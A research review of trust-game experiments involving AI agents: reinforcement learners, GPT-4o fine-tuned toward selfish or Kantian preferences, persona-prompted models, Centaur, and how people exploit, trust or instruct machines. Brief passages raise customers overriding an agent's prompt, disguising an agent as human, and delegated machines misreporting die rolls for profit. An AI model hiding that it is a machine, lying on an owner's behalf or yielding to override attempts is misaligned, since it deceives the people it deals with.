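Some agents learn to trust without being given a human value. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and repeats the ones that earn rewards. Nobandegani and colleagues found that their agents trusted when the expected return was high enough. Each agent chose among 11 amounts, from nothing to its whole stake, and counted how often the partner returned something or nothing for each amount. Before every round, it used these counts to draw a plausible chance of return for each amount, then sent the amount with the highest expected earnings. The draws varied widely for amounts it had seldom tried, so it kept trying them until its estimates settled. Ten agents played 20,000 rounds each.

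Some of the programmed partners rewarded larger transfers. Suppose the agent has 10 dollars and the amount sent triples. If the agent sends everything, one such partner returns all 30 dollars half of the time, for an average gain of 5 dollars. If the agent sends 5 dollars, the partner returns half of the resulting 15 dollars a quarter of the time, for an average loss of about 3 dollars. The agents learned to send everything. People typically send about half, which would lose them money on average against this partner.

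Such an agent would probably also end up sending everything to human second movers, because Johnson and Mislin's average return of 37.2 per cent is just above the third it needs to break even. The agent learns to predict its partner's behaviour but acquires no concern for her payoff, so unlike Cox's first movers, it would send nothing to someone who could not return anything.

In *Trust and Trustworthiness*, Wu and colleagues trained deep neural networks with no prior knowledge of trust by having them play the trust game against one another. They report that the agents came to act in trusting and trustworthy ways, with choices close to those of human subjects.

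The trustworthiness needs explaining, because a second mover that learns only from its own payoffs gains nothing by returning money in an isolated round. If it learns to return money anyway, doing so must have increased its total payoff during training, perhaps because partners who got nothing back stopped sending. An agent trained this way may still return money to partners it meets only once, but further training in those conditions would remove this behavior.

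### Fine-tuning on examples from a utility function

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a small set of examples so that its answers resemble them. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They wanted one to maximize only its own payoff and the other to act as a *homo moralis*, which also weighs what it would earn if its partner followed the same strategy.

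Each version learned from 400 examples of sequential prisoner's dilemmas, where one player cooperates or defects and the other sees this before choosing. For each example, the researchers varied the payoffs, solved for the best strategy under the chosen utility function and wrote out the solution step by step. In a selfish example, mutual cooperation gives each player 81, mutual defection gives each 38, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 90 and the cooperator 34. As second mover, the selfish player defects because 90 is more than 81. As first mover, he cooperates because, if 28 per cent of second movers cooperate after cooperation and 11 per cent after defection, he averages 47.2 by cooperating and 43.7 by defecting.

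A *homo moralis* who puts half her weight on the Kantian term would also cooperate as second mover. Two players who did so would get 81 each, while two who exploited a cooperator would average 62. In four fifths of the examples, the right answer differed from what other types of player, such as altruists, would choose, which made it harder for the model to learn altruism from examples meant to teach Kantian morality.

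Only the beliefs in this procedure, such as the 28 and 11 per cent, come from human data. Lu and colleagues describe them as the rates at which van Leeuwen and Alger's participants cooperated, but they match the rates the participants expected of others. The actual rates were 31 and 6 per cent. Lu and colleagues chose the Kantian weight of 0.5 themselves, and it is five times the estimate for people. The study therefore tests whether fine-tuning can instil a chosen preference, which a designer would need to know before trying to instil a human one.

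To test the result, the researchers had each version play van Leeuwen and Alger's 18 games 50 times and fitted the same utility function to its choices. The table gives the rates for the six trust games and the parameters for all 18.

| Player | Trusted | Returned | α (dislike of being behind) | β (dislike of being ahead) | κ (Kantian weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 44% | 33% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
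| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 97% | 95% | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Selfish version (target: all zero) | 100% | 55% | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Kantian version (target: κ = 0.5, others zero) | 99% | 88% | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The selfish version never cooperated as second mover in the prisoner's dilemma, the game its training examples came from. In the trust games, it returned money more than half the time, although a selfish second mover should never return any. It also returned money more often when keeping it paid more. In the trust games where returning money gives both players 50 points, it did so 40 per cent of the time when the second mover could keep 80 points and 82 per cent when she could keep 90. The rate for people fell from 27 to 18 per cent. Raising the second mover's payoff to 90 also cuts the first mover's from 20 points to 10, so concern for the first mover might explain the selfish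 version's increase, but the training was meant to leave no such concern.

The selfish version's first moves are not very rational either. Given how often the human participants returned money, trusting them earns more than not trusting them in only three of the six trust games. A first mover who always trusts earns an average of 30.2 points a game, barely more than the 30 from never trusting, while one who trusts only in those three games earns 33.9. The version's own stated expectations favoured trusting in five of the six games, so its mistakes came more from its forecasts than from its reasoning. It did not retain the human beliefs from its training even in the prisoner's dilemma. In the training examples, the chance that a second mover cooperates after a defection was 11 per cent, but the selfish version estimated it at 46 per cent.

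Much of this does not show in the fitted parameters. The selfish version's β and κ, both meant to be zero, ended up close to the human values. Someone who checked only those two numbers might conclude that the agent was well calibrated to people, although it trusts more than twice as often as they do. Lu and colleagues treat the parameters as a summary of behaviour and do not claim that these recover the model's real preferences.

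The Kantian version came closer to its target for κ but also developed a strong, unintended aversion to being ahead. Results in the ultimatum game departed further from the theory. According to Lu and colleagues, a Kantian responder accepts any offer, but their Kantian version accepted the lowest offer in only 2 per cent of runs. The selfish version always rejected it, and so received 10 points instead of 15.

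The researchers also tested the agents outside the games, as sellers in a simulated market. Two copies of the same agent set prices for 300 rounds, and the researchers ran each pairing three times with each prompt. Ordinary competition would give a price of 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would charge 1.93. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, the original GPT-4o charged 1.84 on average over the last rounds, the selfish version 1.73 and the Kantian version 1.64. When the prompt stressed competition, the Kantian version charged 1.44, slightly less than the competitive price.

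Lu and colleagues consider the low price consistent with Kantian preferences, but their formula implies a higher one. The formula uses what a seller would earn if both sellers followed the same strategy, and two sellers earn most when both charge the monopoly price. Lu and colleagues do not solve their demand equation for a single round, but doing so gives a price of about 1.71 for two sellers with a κ of 0.5. Customers do not appear in the formula, so a true *homo moralis* would overcharge them. The agents' lower prices are good for customers but must have come from something other than the utility function.

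The researchers also asked the agents to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to buy a self-driving car that sacrifices its passengers when this saves more lives. The selfish version answered 20 when a family member would be in the car and 87.5 when a co-worker would. The Kantian version answered about 66 in both cases. With a family member on board, the selfish version rated its willingness to buy a car that always protects its passengers at 0. A selfish buyer ought to want that car, so this rating conflicts with Lu and colleagues' interpretation that the selfish version's answers show self-interest.

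Fine-tuning clearly changed how GPT-4o played, and 400 examples take little work to make. Someone who wanted the agent to play like a person could replace the chosen weights with estimates from people and include trust games among the examples. They should also draw some of the answers from a logit rule, because examples that always contain the best strategy teach the agent a consistency that people do not have.

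### Describing a player in the prompt

Lu and colleagues also tried telling GPT-4o, in general terms, to be selfish or Kantian. Average cooperation changed but stayed high, and the model's choices did not vary with the payoffs as either theory requires. Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, got better results from prompts by searching for the descriptions that best reproduce human choices, without including a utility function.

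The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that it was a player with a profile such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5", then gave it the instructions for a game and recorded its choice. They call the list of numbers a type vector. The five traits are altruism, risk aversion, fairness, strategic sophistication and trust. Each vector sets at least one trait to a level from 1 to 5 and leaves out the rest, which makes 7,775 possible vectors. The researchers collected ten choices for each vector in each of ten roles, including both roles of the investment game.

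The human data are 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people from more than 35 countries, all made on MobLab, a platform for classroom economics experiments. Many of the participants received no money for their choices. Jackson and colleagues cite evidence that MobLab results broadly resemble laboratory ones, and point out that they use the data to illustrate a method. The lack of payment matters more if the fitted vectors are to govern an agent that handles real money, because unpaid students lose nothing by being generous.

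#### Matching a population

To match the choices of all the people who played a role, the researchers mix several vectors and choose a weight for each. They measure the mismatch as the average amount the model's choices would have to shift to reproduce the human distribution. Suppose half of the first movers send nothing and half send 100 dollars, while the model without a profile always sends 50. The distance is then 50 dollars. An equal mixture of a vector that makes the model send nothing and one that makes it send all 100 dollars reduces the distance to zero.

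As the example suggests, a mixture can match almost any distribution if its vectors produce a wide enough range of choices. Jackson and colleagues also fitted the weights separately for each role, so the mixtures for first and second movers may describe different populations. A close match therefore shows that the prompts can produce choices as varied as people's, which the model does not do without a profile, but it does not show why people choose as they do.

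Risk aversion, not trust, was the best single trait for matching first movers in the investment game. This fits Karlan's suspicion that the Peruvian women who passed more coins were gambling, but the support is weak. The result concerns how GPT-4.1 responds to the words "risk aversion" and "trust", and Jackson and colleagues warn that a good fit does not establish people's motives. When they tried deliberately irrelevant traits, such as how much milk someone takes in coffee, one of them still matched individuals better than the default prompt. Changing the level of that trait made the model's choices vary, and some happened to be closer to each person's.

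#### Matching one person

An agent for a particular owner would need a single vector that fits her in every game. Jackson and colleagues searched for such a vector for each of the 1,734 people who had played at least five roles. They measured error as the gap between the person's choice and the model's, as a share of the possible range, averaged over the games. The median error was 29 per cent with the default prompt and 13 per cent with the best single trait.

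For 448 people, about a quarter, no vector came within 10 per cent. The successful matches are also less impressive than they look, because each person made only five to eight choices and the search covered thousands of vectors.

In a better test, the researchers hid one game, found the vector that best fit a person's choices in the other games, and used it to predict that person's choice in the hidden game. For comparison, they trained a machine-learning model on other people's choices in the hidden game, an advantage the vectors did not have. The vectors' error was 1.11 times the model's. The error was 1.43 times the model's when the prediction was a random person's choice, and 1.73 times when it was a random number.

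The figure of 1.11 makes the result look somewhat better than it is, because it uses whichever number of traits scored best in each game on the same hidden choices. With the same traits for every game, the best result was 1.24, using strategic sophistication alone.

The first mover in the investment game was among the hardest to predict. The best vectors missed by about 36 dollars out of 100, the machine-learning model by 32 and a random number by 39. Predicting the median of 30 dollars for everybody would probably do as well as the vectors, because the average distance from the median can't exceed the standard deviation, which was 36 dollars for first movers as a whole. The people in this test may have varied more or less than that, though. A fitted vector therefore seems almost useless for predicting how much a particular person will entrust to a stranger. The vectors did better with second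 movers, where the best ones missed the amount returned by about 34 dollars out of 150, against 48 for a random number.

The vectors may also need refitting whenever the model changes. Jackson and colleagues varied one trait at a time in four newer models and found that the traits usually shifted choices in the same direction as in GPT-4.1. But they did not repeat the full fitting with the newer models, and an agent can respond to altruism in the right direction and still return too much or too little.

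### Selecting descriptions from people's records

Jackson and colleagues chose their five traits from the literature before fitting. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a larger set of candidate features and keeps those that bring simulated outcomes closer to human ones. One language model reads the record of how a person played and scores features of the behaviour from 0 to 10, citing evidence for each score. A second model plays the game with the resulting profile in its prompt. The researchers then test the selected features on new participants under new rules.

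They did this for three families of games, none of which is a trust game. The first was the public-goods game. In the second, three people traded chips that were worth different amounts to each of them. In the third, two players each requested a sum (from 11 to 20 in the classic version) and received it, plus a bonus if they asked for exactly one less than the other player. The scores below compare distributions of outcomes under the new rules. A score of 0 corresponds to a simulation with no information about people, and 100 to the match expected between two samples of people.

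| Game | No profile | Best single feature | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −1.0 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Bargaining | 40.5 | 77.5 | 53.1 |
| Money requests | 12.2 | 73.5 | 70.8 |

The best feature in the public-goods game was how sharply a person cuts contributions after others behave badly. Reproducing the trust-game results also seemed to require this kind of rule for responding to other people, more than a fixed level of generosity. Information about which players tend to make or seek promises made the simulation worse than no profile, so a true description of a person can still mislead the model simulating them.

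Profiles were much less reliable across families of games. Profiles from the money-request game scored −68.0 when applied to the public-goods game, far worse than no profile. Public-goods profiles, however, improved the simulation of money requests. Na and colleagues suggest that records of repeated interaction may reveal more about a person than a single number does. That would also help explain why Jackson and colleagues' vectors, which they fitted to at least four other games, carried over somewhat better to a new one. For trust games, a cautious reading is that a profile from one version may well help with another, but a profile from a different kind of game needs its own test.

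Even within a family of games, an agent can score well while responding badly to incentives. In the money-request games, the profiles brought the overall distribution of requests closer to the human one across groups of similar games. But when Na and colleagues compared simulated and human requests under exactly the same payoffs, the simulation without a profile did better. With profiles, the model made roughly the right requests, but in the wrong games. A similar agent in a trust game might return money two thirds of the time overall, but do so when returning it is expensive and not when it is cheap.

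### Training on human choices directly

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, directly on people's choices instead of reducing people to parameters or traits. Their training set, Psych-101, contains 160 psychology experiments described in words, with more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people. The training counted only errors in predicting those choices, so the model did not have to learn to reproduce the instructions.

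The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people left out of the training better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. It also did well in several kinds of experiment absent from the training data, including economic games. The work later appeared in *Nature* as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025).

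One test of Centaur used an earlier study in which people predicted the moves of either other people or an artificial player in four two-player economic games. When Centaur simulated those participants, its predictions were right 64 per cent of the time for human players and 35 per cent for the artificial one. The people in the original study had shown the same kind of gap, so Centaur reproduced their difficulty in predicting an artificial player as well as their skill at predicting other people. That skill could help an agent that has to anticipate customers, but an agent that trades with other companies' software would do better without the difficulty.

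Predicting someone's move is also different from deciding what to do with their money. The test doesn't measure how often Centaur would return money as second mover, or whether it would respond to the cost of doing so as people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of how people interpret such results, argues that a fine-tuned model's performance in experiments can't be judged without first examining its training data carefully. The risk for a designer is that a model may predict well in a new game because it resembles games in the training data, but fail in an actual negotiation that resembles none of them.

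Centaur also has no trustworthiness parameter that the designer can raise if she finds that people return money less often than she thinks an agent should. With an explicit utility function, she can raise the weight on the other player's payoff, and with a type vector she can at least raise the altruism score and check how the agent's behavior changes.

### Simulating people and acting for an owner

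Jackson, Na, Binz and their colleagues all want to model human behaviour, so they count a method as successful when its output resembles what people did. An agent that holds a customer's money has to meet a different standard. Suppose a mixture of type vectors simulates second movers perfectly, with two thirds of its weight on vectors that return money and one third on vectors that keep it. If the designer draws a new vector for each customer, a randomly selected third of those who trust the agent lose their money. If she picks one vector for all customers instead, she can't use the mixture's fit to judge the agent she has built.

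If one player in a simulated population returns 10 dollars too much and another returns 10 dollars too little, the errors cancel out in the average. But if an agent makes the same errors with two customers, the one who got too little is still 10 dollars short.

None of the trust games in these studies put an owner's money at risk, and the agents themselves had nothing to gain or lose. Lu and colleagues call their business implications illustrative and say these implications need testing in real deployments. Before such a test, someone would have to check whether the agent keeps to its settings when a partner argues with it. A type vector is only a few lines of text, so a customer's messages might override it. These trust games did not test for this, because the partners could not talk to the agent.

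The same methods carry less risk when a designer uses them to forecast what people will do. A fitted mixture or a model like Centaur could estimate the chance that a person will return money, and an ordinary program could use that estimate to decide how much of the owner's money to risk. If the forecast is wrong, the owner loses some money or misses a profitable deal, but the customer is no worse off than if the agent had refused to deal. The forecast would still be based mostly on data from games between people, and a customer may behave differently when she knows she is dealing with a machine.

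## Experiments with people who face, teach or instruct machines

Experimenters have studied people who face an AI agent as a partner, who teach it by supplying the choices it learns from, and who instruct it to act for them. People often play differently in these situations than they do with one another.

### Facing a machine that acts for someone else

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people in the United Kingdom play five games online, including a trust game. In every pair, an early version of ChatGPT could make one player's decision for her. She still received the money, so her partner's choices affected a person even when the machine decided for her.

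Each player in the trust game started with 5 units of play money, which the researchers later converted into pounds. The first mover could keep everything or send 2 units, which became 6. The second mover could return any part of the 6, and the first mover needed 2 back to break even.

In four of the six versions of the experiment, people without AI support made two decisions, one for a human partner and one for ChatGPT as the partner. Sixty-two per cent of them trusted ChatGPT, and 74 per cent trusted a human. As second movers, they returned an average of 2.35 units when ChatGPT had moved first and 2.55 when a person had. They also cooperated less with ChatGPT in the other games. The preprint, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), gives 73 per cent for trust in humans but otherwise the same trust-game averages.

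The published version rightly drops "welfare" from the title. People's reactions to ChatGPT lowered payoffs, but its own decisions often raised them because it always cooperated in two of the games. In the trust game, it often trusted others but returned little when they trusted it. The people who declined to trust it were therefore right, although they received no feedback from which they could have learned this.

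The reason second movers returned less is not as clear. Participants said they cared less about equality when the AI decided for the other person. They may also have felt they owed less to someone who had not personally chosen to trust them. Dvorak and colleagues found no significant change in an index of how people respond to intentions, but the index combines the amount returned with the lowest offer a person would accept in the ultimatum game. Against ChatGPT, the amount returned fell and the lowest acceptable offer rose, so the two changes partly cancel out. The 8 per cent drop is far smaller than the halving that McCabe, Rigdon and Smith saw when they removed the first mover's choice.

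In half of the versions, the player with AI support answered seven questions about herself, such as whether she preferred selfishness or altruism, and ChatGPT received her answers in its prompt. Partners thought this calibration made ChatGPT's decisions somewhat more like hers, but they treated ChatGPT no better. They also behaved much the same whether she had chosen to hand the decision to ChatGPT or a random draw had assigned it.

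### When no other person loses money

The drop is much larger in an experiment where the machine plays for itself. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) had 403 people in the United States play a binary trust game once, against either an anonymous person or an AI agent. If the first mover stopped, both players got 30 points. If the first mover trusted, the second mover could return, which gave each player 70, or keep, which gave the second mover 100 and the first mover nothing. The researchers made the AI agent choose at the same rates as people had, and told participants that developers were building it to reason much as people do.

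In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) ran the same game with 397 people in Japan. The last column of the table shows what each kind of first mover earns on average by trusting, calculated from the return rates, with the payoff from stopping in brackets.

| Experiment and partner | People who trusted this partner | What people returned to it | What it earns by trusting |
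|---|---|---|---|
| UK, human | 74% | 2.55 of 6 units | 5.55 (5) |
| UK, ChatGPT acting for a person | 62% | 2.35 of 6 units | 5.35 (5) |
| US, human | 74% | 75% returned | 53 (30) |
| US, AI agent | 78% | 34% returned | 24 (30) |
| Japan, human | 68% | 66% returned | 46 (30) |
| Japan, AI agent | 79% | 56% returned | 39 (30) |

Most of the American second movers expected the machine to trust them. Before they learned what it had done, 83 per cent predicted that it would, compared with 79 per cent of those facing a person, so low expectations of the machine do not explain why they kept the money. To test whether people wanted to beat the machine, Karpus and colleagues used the stag hunt, a game in which betraying a cooperative partner leaves a player ahead of the partner but with less money than cooperating would bring. People cooperated with the AI agent nearly as often as with a person,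 80 per cent against 86, so a wish to beat the machine does not explain their behaviour either. They seem to exploit a machine when doing so earns them more money.

The change is large enough to rule out one reading of the parameters. Returning costs the second mover 30 points, so if returning has a value of K points to her, the logit rule gives

$$\lambda(K_{\text{human}} - 30) = \ln(55/18) \approx 1.12, \qquad \lambda(K_{\text{machine}} - 30) = \ln(26/51) \approx -0.67$$

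With λ at 0.1 per point, K falls from about 41 points to 23. Careless play against the machine cannot explain this alone, because a lower λ moves the return rate towards 50 per cent but never past it, and the rate fell from well above half to well below. Whatever K measures, these players valued returning money to a machine less than returning it to a person.

Guilt may be part of the reason. Americans who had exploited a cooperative AI agent, in this game or in a prisoner's dilemma, rated their guilt at 0.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 in Japan. Karpus and colleagues had predicted that Japanese participants would exploit the machine too, though perhaps less, but the difference in Japan between 66 and 56 per cent was not statistically significant. They describe exploitation as "absent in Japan" in their summary, which slightly overstates the result, because the data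 are also compatible with a fairly large drop. The gap between the two countries is better established, so no single correction can convert human-to-human data into human-to-machine data.

The British and American results could differ because of who loses the money. Razin and Feigh (2021), in *Committing to interdependence*, note that a robot's payoffs in a game may stand for those of its owner, manufacturer, designer or insurer. Anyone who shortchanged ChatGPT in the British experiment also shortchanged a fellow participant, whereas the American experiment had no such person. When Karpus and colleagues repeated the trust game and told half the participants that the AI agent earned money for an institution, people still exploited it. People may therefore be less willing to exploit a machine that plays for an individual than one that plays for an organisation, which would be bad for companies.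 But the experiments also differ in other ways. The British players could return part of the money, and they decided about a human and a machine side by side, which may have led them to keep the two amounts close.

Earlier research is consistent with the American result. *The art of compensation* summarises a review of more than 90 experiments with computerised players, which concluded that people play more selfishly when some of the players are artificial, and try to exploit the artificial ones. In one later experiment, groups of three humans and three AI agents were no better at avoiding a shared loss than groups of six humans, but the humans in the mixed groups earned more.

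### What exploitation means for a reliable agent

An agent that reliably returns money is not exposed to this in a single trust game, because it moves second and the person who trusts it gains from doing so. It does need people to trust it, and in the table between 62 and 79 per cent did, without any evidence of how it would behave. In Smith and Wilson's game, a strict agent earns as much as the average second mover if about 62 per cent of people trust it. The games differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that reliably returning money is affordable.

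The risk arises when the agent moves first. In the American game, trusting earns more points on average than stopping if at least 43 per cent of second movers return the trust. A designer who only had data on people playing with other people would expect 75 per cent to do so and let the agent trust everyone. Only 34 per cent would return the agent's trust, so it would average 24 points instead of the 30 it could have had by stopping. In Japan, the same agent would earn more by trusting than by stopping.

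A reliable agent can also be exploited if the person moves again after it honours her trust. Karpus and colleagues tested this with a three-step game. The person first decides whether to rely on her partner. The partner can then stop or be kind, although kindness can't earn the partner more than stopping would. After a kind move, she either splits the money equally, at a dollar each, or takes two dollars and leaves nothing. At this step, 43 per cent of people split the money with a human partner, compared with 22 per cent with an AI agent. Only about 50 people in each group reached the last step, so the exact rates are uncertain. A shop's agent that refunds customers before they send back the goods is in much the same position.

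Karpus and colleagues warn that publicising AI as benevolent by default could encourage people to exploit it. The obvious protection is to change the order of moves, for example by refunding customers only when the returned parcel arrives. Making the agent less trustworthy instead would punish people who had done nothing wrong.

Another possible protection is to hide that the agent is a machine. In the remaining versions of the British experiment, people couldn't tell whether a person or ChatGPT had decided, and they played as they did with humans, although they expected others to use ChatGPT. Parameters from human play would therefore carry over best to a disguised agent. Karpus and colleagues fear that people who suspect a disguise might start to treat real humans worse. The experiment showed no sign of this, but a single session without feedback is a weak test. The disguise also may not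 last once the agent has to write, as it must in a negotiation. Independent raters generally could not identify ChatGPT's decisions, but in four of the five games they did better than chance once they saw its written reasons.

### Twenty rounds with the same machine

People seem more forgiving of machines than of humans when they deal with them repeatedly. Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, had 148 adults play 20 rounds of a trust game as first movers with each of six partners, some labelled human and others AI. A program controlled every partner and returned money in 25, 50 or 75 per cent of rounds. Participants at first invested equally often in both kinds of partner, but over time they invested more often in those labelled AI. They were also less likely to stop investing after a partner labelled AI had kept their money.

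To explain this, Tan and colleagues fitted a reinforcement-learning model, in which a player revises an expectation after each round. In its usual form, the rule is

$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(\text{outcome} - V_{\text{old}})$$

where *V* is the expected chance of return, the outcome is 1 if the partner returns and 0 if not, and η is the learning rate. Suppose someone expects a 60 per cent chance of return and the partner keeps the money. With η = 0.3, her expectation drops to 42 per cent, and with η = 0.1 only to 54. If she needs even odds to invest, she stops in one case and continues in the other. Participants had a lower learning rate for bad outcomes with AI partners than with human ones, while their learning from good outcomes and their starting expectations did not differ significantly.

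Their choices were also more random with AI partners, which means a lower λ in the logit rule. This may explain some of the extra investment. Someone who understands that a partner returns money a quarter of the time should seldom invest, and randomness raises an investment rate near zero towards one half.

Participants' investment in human partners fell faster the less those partners returned, but with AI partners the return rate had no significant effect on how investment changed over time. It is therefore debatable whether participants trusted AI more or just paid less attention to what it did. This pattern helps the owner of a reliable agent, since one mistake will not drive customers away. But it also protects the owner of a dishonest agent, and it gives less reason to hope that customers will reward machines for being honest.

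Repetition is the main difference from the British experiment, where people made one decision about each kind of partner and never learned the result. Dvorak and colleagues say their findings may not hold in repeated play, because people could correct their misconceptions about AI. That cannot be the whole explanation, because neither Tan and colleagues' participants nor the American first movers had any initial distrust to correct. The British players also knew that the AI was ChatGPT, knew that it was standing in for another participant, and saw a human alternative as they decided. Any of these could have lowered their trust. The repeated game has a weakness too. Its "human" partners were programs, and participants may have doubted that they were human, as with simulated partners in Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis.

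The evidence does not establish whether people will trust an agent that moves second more or less than they would trust a person. The designer would have to measure this with her own agent, over as many rounds as customers will have with it.

### Teaching a machine

Collecting such data is also difficult because people play differently when they know that a machine will learn from them. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies of this effect using the ultimatum game. Participants received offers from other people or an AI, and some knew beforehand that their responses would train an AI to play.

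According to WashU, the researchers' university, each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants and payouts of $1 to $6. People who thought they were training an AI were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when this cost them money. They kept doing so after the researchers told them the training had ended.

If people reject more offers when they believe an AI is learning from them, their choices would distort a fitted parameter. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, α measures how much a person dislikes having less than the other player. When a responder is offered 3 dollars out of 10, accepting scores 3 − 4α and rejecting scores 0, so she rejects the offer if her α is above 0.75. If 30 people in 100 reject it in an ordinary experiment, and 45 do when they believe an AI is learning from them, a researcher using the second result would conclude that 45 per cent of people have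 an α above 0.75, although 15 of those 45 would have accepted under ordinary conditions. An agent with the resulting parameters would reject offers that its owner would have accepted.

Nobody has shown the same effect in a trust game. Second movers might return more money to set the machine a good example, and the data would then make people look more trustworthy than they are. First movers are harder to predict because they might want to teach the machine either generosity or caution.

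Saying nothing about the purpose would avoid this problem, but it conflicts with the duty to tell participants what their data are for. It would be better to tell a randomly chosen half of them and compare the two groups. Telling everyone and then announcing halfway through that the training is over would not work, because the changed behaviour persists. Older data are less likely to have this problem. The students whose choices Smith and Wilson pooled were not thinking about a machine, so the problem does not affect Wang and colleagues' estimate, which may have other faults.

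The studies do not establish that people who demand more fairness when teaching a machine are revealing how they think it ought to behave. If they are, their changed choices may be the better data for anyone who wants the standard to be people's moral beliefs and not their typical conduct. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* notes that the researchers did not ask participants about their motives, and quotes Kool's suggestion that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, distinguish an intuitive response driven by social norms from a deliberate attempt to gain something. Data from people who are following a norm could help set a standard for the machine, but data from people who hope to meet a more generous machine later show only what they want from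 it.

People can also teach a machine without meaning to. Karpus and colleagues point out that machines that learn from dealing with people may come to expect less cooperation and then offer less. In their American game, an agent that began by expecting people to repay it as often as they repay other people would trust at first, find that only a third repaid it, and learn to stop. The third who would have repaid it would then get 30 points instead of 70 because the others had not.

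### Instructing a machine

A person who owns an agent decides how it will treat others but does not have to carry out the decision herself. *Human cooperation when acting through autonomous machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) found that this made people more cooperative. Participants faced dilemmas that set their own comfort against a collective interest such as the environment. Those who programmed a self-driving car to act for them cooperated more often than those who decided as drivers. The paper supports the explanation that programming makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent, so people think more about wider goals.

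In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants could earn more by having a machine misreport a die roll. Requests for cheating rose most when people could choose the data the machine learned from or set it a general goal such as profit, instead of having to tell it exactly what to do.

These results can both be right, because the tasks differ in ways that should matter. Someone who programs a car's response to a particular situation has to make any selfish choice explicit, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lie to the machine and avoid thinking of it as her own. The people programming cars could give up some comfort for the common good, while those turning the dial could make money by lying. Selfish drivers also made things worse for the other people in their group, whereas false reports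 of a die roll mainly cost the experimenters.

On this account, the form of the instruction would matter a good deal in a trust game. If owners set up an agent by answering "When someone trusts your agent with money, should it return their share?", most might well say yes. If they instead choose a setting for how hard the agent should pursue profit, the same owners may choose one that keeps the money. This is a guess, since neither study used a trust game. It would be easy to test by having people instruct a second mover in both ways and comparing the return rates.

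In the British experiment, participants let ChatGPT decide whether to trust in 51 per cent of cases when their partner would know they had delegated and in 55 per cent when the partner would not. Across all the games, the figures were 38 and 41 per cent. Dvorak and colleagues suggest that delegation can help people avoid blame for selfish choices. Delegating also meant participants did not have to write a justification, so some may have done it just to save effort. They could not give ChatGPT any instructions about the game. At most, they could answer the seven questions about their personality, and they delegated no more often when they had that option.

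### Which data the proposal needs

Wang and colleagues want to put K into an AI that plays non-cooperative games with people, so those people will be facing a machine. But K also determines how the machine acts, so whoever sets it is instructing a machine. Data from people playing other people don't exactly match either situation.

To predict how people will treat the agent, a designer should use the choices of people who know they are playing a machine. The experiment should match the agent's intended setting in who loses when people keep the money, what country they live in, and how many times they will meet the agent. For an agent that moves first, this prediction largely determines how much to risk, and the difference between 75 and 34 per cent is enough to reverse the decision.

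To decide how an agent should behave with other people's money, designers need data from people who are giving it instructions. These people should state explicitly what the agent will do in each case, without knowing whether they will be its owner or the person who trusts it. Choices from people who think they are training an AI might serve as a second source, but only once researchers know why those people change their play. Until then, designers should keep such choices separate from data on ordinary play.

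Using the forecast to set the agent's conduct would be a serious mistake. In the American experiment, two out of three people kept the money when the machine trusted them, so an agent that followed the forecast would keep the money of people who trusted it just as often.
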